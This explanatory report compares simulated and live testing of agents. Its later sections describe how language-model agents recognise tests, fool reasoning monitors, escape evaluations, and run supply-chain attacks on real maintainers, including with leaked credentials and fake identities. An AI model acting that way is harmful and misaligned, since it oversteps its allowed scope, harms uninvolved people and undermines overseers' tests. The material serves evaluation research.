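The main example is an agent that plays the Atari game Pong. In the normal game, which stood in for the world model, the agent scores the maximum of 21. In an altered game, which stood in for the real world, the screen occasionally goes blank for a step, and the agent scores 15. The agent recovers from most of the blank screens within a few moves, but two of them, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the entire six-point drop. The first didn't start to affect the score until about step 600, so someone watching the game would probably have blamed the wrong moment.

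To find these steps, Li and colleagues replay the recorded live run many times. In each replay, the world model determines what happens at a chosen set of steps, and they keep the recorded events at all other steps for as long as the replay stays on the recorded path. If replacing a step raises the final score, the difference at that step was part of the cause. They keep the recorded events for the same reason one holds chance fixed when asking about a single late delivery.

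Two errors can interact, so each step's share of the blame is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average improvement from correcting that step, over all possible orders of correcting the steps one by one. Suppose correcting only the first blank screen in the Pong game would recover 2 points, correcting only the second would recover 3, and correcting both would recover all 6. Correcting the first screen adds 2 points if done before the second and 3 if done after, so the first screen's share is 2.5 points. Correcting the second adds 3 points if done before the first and 4 if done after, so its share is 3.5.

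A game of 1,750 steps has far too many combinations of steps to try them all. Li and colleagues therefore split the game in half, treat each half as a single step, and discard any block that makes no difference. They repeat this with the remaining blocks and reach individual steps after 11 rounds. For games of up to 3,000 steps, this took 156 replays. Without the splitting, the same calculation needed an average of 4,200 replays for 300-step games and usually failed on longer ones, even with 5,000 replays.

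Results were similar in CoinRun, where a simulated wind made some jumps fall short. In one run of 1,000 steps, two short jumps out of about ten accounted for the entire loss. A world model's average prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulated test can be trusted, since hundreds of errors may be harmless while a single one can make the model miss an accident.

The method assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects don't cancel out. If one error helps the agent and another in the same block hurts it equally, the block will seem harmless and the search will discard it. The experiments were easier than a real investigation would be, because Li and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and none of the world models was learned. When a replay left the recorded path, they could run the altered game to find out what would have happened next. A tester can't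 do that with a physical warehouse and would have to rely on the same world model whose errors they are investigating.

The method also assigns blame to steps, so a tester still has to work out which component is responsible. If most of the blame falls on the step where the robot enters the spill, the tester can use recordings of its network to see which rules were active then. The tester can also see where to improve the simulator, in this case by collecting live data on how the wheels behave in oil.

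### Correcting many simulated trials with a few live ones

A tester can also correct for a simulator's average error without finding its cause. To do this, the tester runs a few trials both live and in simulation, from matching starting states, and measures how far apart the results are.

Suppose a simulator gives the warehouse robot a success rate of 80% over 1,000 starting states. The staff then take another 50 states and run each one both ways. The robot succeeds in 39 of these in simulation (78%) and 35 live (70%). The simulator is 8 points too optimistic on the paired states, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8, or 72%. In general, with $N$ simulated results $f_j$ and $n$ pairs of a live result $Y_i$ and a simulated one $f_i$, the estimate is

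$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela and colleagues applied it to robots, with a way to compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. A bad simulator makes the interval wider but still valid, because the paired trials measure the simulator's error. The guarantee depends on drawing the states at random from the situations the tester cares about. If the staff choose the 50 easiest states for the live trials, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

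The simulator saves work only if its results agree with live results from the same state often enough. If the two disagree in 8 of the example's 50 pairs, with the robot succeeding only in simulation in six and only live in two, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 6.5 for the 50 live trials alone. Getting the same precision without a simulator would take about 65 live trials, so the simulator saves about 15. If they disagreed in 12 pairs, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the live trials alone, even with 1,000 simulated runs.

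Badithela and colleagues tested $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy that they fine-tuned on several tasks, and a policy trained for a single task. With a physics simulator, they needed 20% to 25% fewer live trials to get similar confidence intervals. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To protect against this, one version of their method also computes an interval from the live trials alone.

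Cutting live trials by a quarter is useful but doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. Even if the saving applied to them, 30,000 live trials would become 22,500. The $3/n$ rule also applies to the paired trials. If simulation and reality agree in all 50 pairs, they could still disagree in up to about 6% of cases, and those could include every serious accident.

### Pairing trials to test one component

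The same idea could test a claim about a single rule. Suppose simulations suggest that the charger rule does harm when there is a spill ahead and the battery is between 7% and 10%. For each state, the tester makes two simulated runs, one with the whole policy and one with the charger rule ablated until the robot is past the spill. The result for that state is the difference between the two runs. The staff then repeat both runs live for a random sample of the states, and the correction becomes

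$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(Y_i^{-h} - Y_i\big) - \big(f_i^{-h} - f_i\big)\Big]$$

where $-h$ marks the runs with the rule ablated.

If ablating the rule raises safe arrivals by 30 percentage points across 1,000 simulated states, live runs in 50 of those states can be used to correct the estimate. If the increase in those 50 states is 28 points in simulation but only 16 live, subtracting the 12-point difference from 30 gives a corrected effect of 18 points. This would take 100 live runs, one with the rule and one without it in each state, and the estimate would still be imprecise. If the live and simulated effects differed in 14 of the 50 states, by a single success or failure each time, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 33 points. The staff could conclude that the rule does harm in these states, but not how much.

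Each live difference is also noisier than a simulated one, because the staff can't repeat the same random events in the warehouse. But they can restrict the trials to states where they expect the rule to have a large effect. The effect averaged over all deliveries would be much too small to detect with 50 pairs.

An easier test, with no accidents, would be a sensible start. The staff can record the charger rule's strength during ordinary deliveries, recreate the same states in the simulator and compare the two strengths. If the spill rule's strength is 90 at a real puddle and zero at the simulated one, there is no point in testing what happens next. This comparison needs only recordings of the network, and each delivery provides many states.

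The robot studies above didn't test components this way. Badithela and colleagues paired live and simulated trials to estimate a whole policy's success, and the others compared the scores of whole policies or the effects of changing a scene. The test that blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws checked a prediction about one component in the target environment, but there was no separate simulator to validate. Häon and colleagues came closer by editing robot policies in both simulated and physical tests, but they used different policies in the two settings. Making the same edit to one policy in simulation and on the physical robot, from matching starting states, would provide the pairs this correction needs.

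## Risks of simulated and live testing for language-model agents

Many agents are now language models that work mainly in text. They read instructions, reason in writing, and call tools that send emails, edit files or run programs. Because they learn about their situation from text, a tester can construct a hypothetical state by writing it. A second language model can simulate the rest of the environment by playing the users and generating the files and the tools' replies.

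Suppose a warehouse's managers give a language model access to their email and delivery records, and want to know whether it would falsify a record to hide a late order. A tester describes a late order and an angry customer in the agent's instructions. When the agent asks for the delivery record, a second language model invents one. If the agent changes the delivery time, the second model replies that the change went through, but the real records don't change.

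The second model acts as a world model. It generates each reply from a history that includes its earlier simulated replies, so the result is an ordinary rollout.

Using a second language model to simulate a delivery system saves the work of programming a copy, but the simulated warehouse contains only what the text mentions. If the agent looks for a backup of a record, the second model has to generate an answer, which may not match the real system.

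Almost all the evidence about simulated and live tests of language-model agents concerns whole policies. The exception is an experiment that suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising that it was being tested.

### Tools that simulate an agent's world

ToolEmu, an early system of this kind introduced by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in 2023, used one language model to imitate the tools and another to look for risky behaviour by the agent. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world.

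Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a more general tool called Petri in October 2025. A model called the auditor writes the target model's instructions, sends it messages as a user, and invents tools and their outputs. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the finished transcript.

Petri's developers have since tried to make these simulations harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and a check that flags implausible actions by the auditor. The latest version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026. Anthropic transferred the project to an independent nonprofit at the same time, as Mitchell reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

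Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism with a win rate, which is how often a Petri transcript passes for the real one when compared with a transcript from actual use. A rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. These tests were for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests, but even the improved transcripts were identified as simulated in about two comparisons in three.

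Testers can also build the simulated environment from real software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", which are working computer networks for fictional companies. Commands actually run on these machines, so no language model has to guess their effects. But a range is still incomplete. The one described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) has no real users and no security staff to respond to an attack.

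Long tasks make this kind of simulation expensive. The cheaper of the two models that broke into that range, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. At that price, the 30,000 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $5 million.

### Mistakes and tampering in the world model

A text-based world model can wrongly predict that a harmful action is safe. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a clean-up script in a world model before running it. The script empties a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The world model assumes that the setting exists, as it does on many machines, and predicts a harmless clean-up. The real machine lacks the setting, so the script deletes system files.

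One test used 700 short scripts, designed to be difficult, on two models trained to predict the behaviour of a computer terminal. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, for 91% of scripts, and the exact output for 48%. The figures for Meta's Code World Model were 77% and 23%.

Both models tended to predict success. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. This bias is a problem in a safety test, which is supposed to find failures.

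Better training would fix only some of these errors, because a world model can't reliably predict what a website will return tomorrow or which of several simultaneous processes will finish first on a particular machine.

If an agent uses a world model to check programs before running them, an attacker who controls part of the agent's input can supply a program that looks harmless in the prediction but does damage on the real machine. Imgrund and colleagues report that attackers can cause wrong predictions with a success rate of up to 95%. That rate matches the result for scripts that depended on the outside environment, whose output Qwen-AgentWorld predicted correctly only 5% of the time. A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily let an attacker do harm, so the 95% figure overstates the danger of any one attack.

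Instructions hidden in the scripts worked less well. Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted the right output for 96% of the scripts that contained them, though the Code World Model managed only 55%. Another weakness is that the world model's memory can retain a password that the agent has deleted from the real system.

Testers face a similar problem because the agent under test writes much of the world model's input. If the agent writes a program that the world model can't follow, the transcript may show a harmless result, even if the agent didn't intend to hide anything. The error rates may not apply to Petri, where a general-purpose model simulates the environment.

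### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is hard to prevent even when the test runs on real software. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 trial in which an agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, even though staff had already tried to remove such clues.

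GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, recognises simulations so readily that its test results can be impossible to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested seven other models but left out GPT-6 Astra because they couldn't be confident in its results.

An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack they were studying. An agent may also behave worse if it decides that the people around it are fictional and so nobody would get hurt.

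Anthropic saw the second pattern when it rebuilt a cybersecurity incident as a simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, always after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is unclear what they would have done to real people. So testers can't assume that an agent will look safer than it is when it recognises a test.

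Researchers can test how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes such an experiment. Researchers found internal representations related to being in a test, suppressed them while the model worked through test scenarios, and compared its behaviour with that of the unedited model. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the scenarios, which suggests that some of the model's good behaviour had depended on recognising the tests.

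Representations that respond to signs of a test might also respond to anything suspicious, including a suspicious request from a real user. Ablating them could then make the model less careful in general, and the extra misbehaviour would not show how it acts when it believes a situation is real. Experiments also need random edits as a control, since these made the Sokoban player take the longer route in about a third of cases.

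In its 2026 analysis of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used its interpretability tools to read a model's activations without changing them. The readings gave weak evidence that the model's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

A test that finds no failures is also hard to interpret when the agent may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the company's findings on evaluation awareness.

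### Tests that reached real systems

Live testing avoids the errors of a simulation, but it can harm people who never agreed to take part. This happened several times in the summer of 2026, in cybersecurity tests that were supposed to use simulated targets.

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal evaluations, as Help Net Security recounts in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

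Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because an outside partner had misconfigured it and left the connection open. The agents had been told that they had no internet access. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic first reported three incidents, affecting three organisations. That search had missed some transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident came to light in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

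In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that were scanning new packages. One company's scanner leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

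The test conditions made these actions more likely. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the intended scope. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and missing filters. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

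The incidents also revealed situations that testers hadn't thought to simulate. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its scope. It learned how its models behave in such an exercise only because the real tests went wrong, and it has since added one to its simulated tests.

### A similar attack inside a full simulation

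In September, AISI reported testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without touching any live systems. In 29.2% of runs, the agent completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra sometimes did it even after AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

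September's 29.2% is not directly comparable with July's 8.2% (10 of 122 runs), because the July count includes any unsanctioned action and the September count includes only completed attacks. The July figure also combines seven models that behaved very differently. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. A human maintainer stopped the worst attack in July, whereas the reviewer in September was simulated and could be easier to fool.

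The September runs also began at a point where trouble was more likely. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agent first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Starting there is a sensible way to study a rare failure, like placing the warehouse robot in front of a spill with a low battery, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to ordinary runs. The July runs weren't fully independent of each other, because one agent left public messages and login details that later agents found and used.

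The simulated and live rates can't be usefully compared even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was included in both tests. It showed the behaviour in one of 35 live runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 15%, so its live rate could be higher or lower than the simulated 6.3%.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes a broader simulation with 54,218 tasks. Astra's behaviour received 34 serious flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol's received 73. Astra therefore did better than the older model across many tasks but worse in the one situation that AISI had staged. A tester who ran only one of these simulations would have been wrong about which model was safer in the other.

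An unrealistic reply can affect a test's result. In the September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. A person might have refused, but Astra received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

UK AISI's September simulation was harmless because it had no connection to the internet. Anthropic's test environments were also meant to be simulations, but they lacked that isolation and became live trials without anyone noticing. UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

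Barriers inside a simulation can fail too. AISI's newest range, reported in December, was disconnected from the internet, but a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The fault put nobody outside at risk, but it made the test easier than its designers intended.

### What the agents believed

Anthropic first said that the models in its incidents had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

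The three models that Anthropic studied closely responded differently to their surroundings. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was an elaborate copy. It stopped when it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on attacking.

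Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion from only about 1% of them.

Anthropic then tested the model in hypothetical states by changing the evidence in the transcript and letting the model continue. When the changes made the internet look more real just before the plan to publish the package, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went beyond the intended environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package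 by its original route.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from AISI's incident in which the agent judged that GitHub, a public site for sharing code, was probably real. The agent still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack with a version of Petri that had no internet access to find out whether better information would have stopped it. In long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's older text with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the agent continue with simulated tools.

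After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

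Asking an agent what it would do in a situation is a poor substitute for running it there, much as people's imagined choices about electric shocks were a poor guide to their real ones. The replays also have a weakness, because an agent that recognized the simulation could be right to ignore the claim that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, however, also attacked in a live run. In a separate set of replays, reported by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, it began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Its behavior in simulation was therefore consistent with the live run at least in that it usually began the attack.

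Part of the explanation may be that the agent tends to continue whatever it is already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. This looks like a heuristic that grows stronger with each step, but nobody has traced it to a component.

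An agent's statements can mislead software monitors as well. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the agent says the test is a simulation, because an agent may say the same about the real world.

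### The two methods compared

| | Simulated test | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for short tasks in a world that a model invents; long runs on a realistic network can cost hundreds of dollars each | Higher, because staff have to supervise the run, contain it and repair any damage |
| Coverage | Many situations, including dangerous ones, but only those that a person or program proposes | Fewer situations, but these can include triggers that nobody suspected |
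| Harm | None to outsiders while the boundary holds | Can affect people who never agreed to take part |
| Fidelity | Invented replies can be plausible and wrong; networks of real software are more accurate but leave out users and defenders | Real consequences, but only under the conditions of the trial |
| Agent's awareness of the test | The agent may recognise the test and behave better, or treat the people in it as fictional and behave worse | The agent may still suspect a test, or mistake real people and systems for simulated ones |
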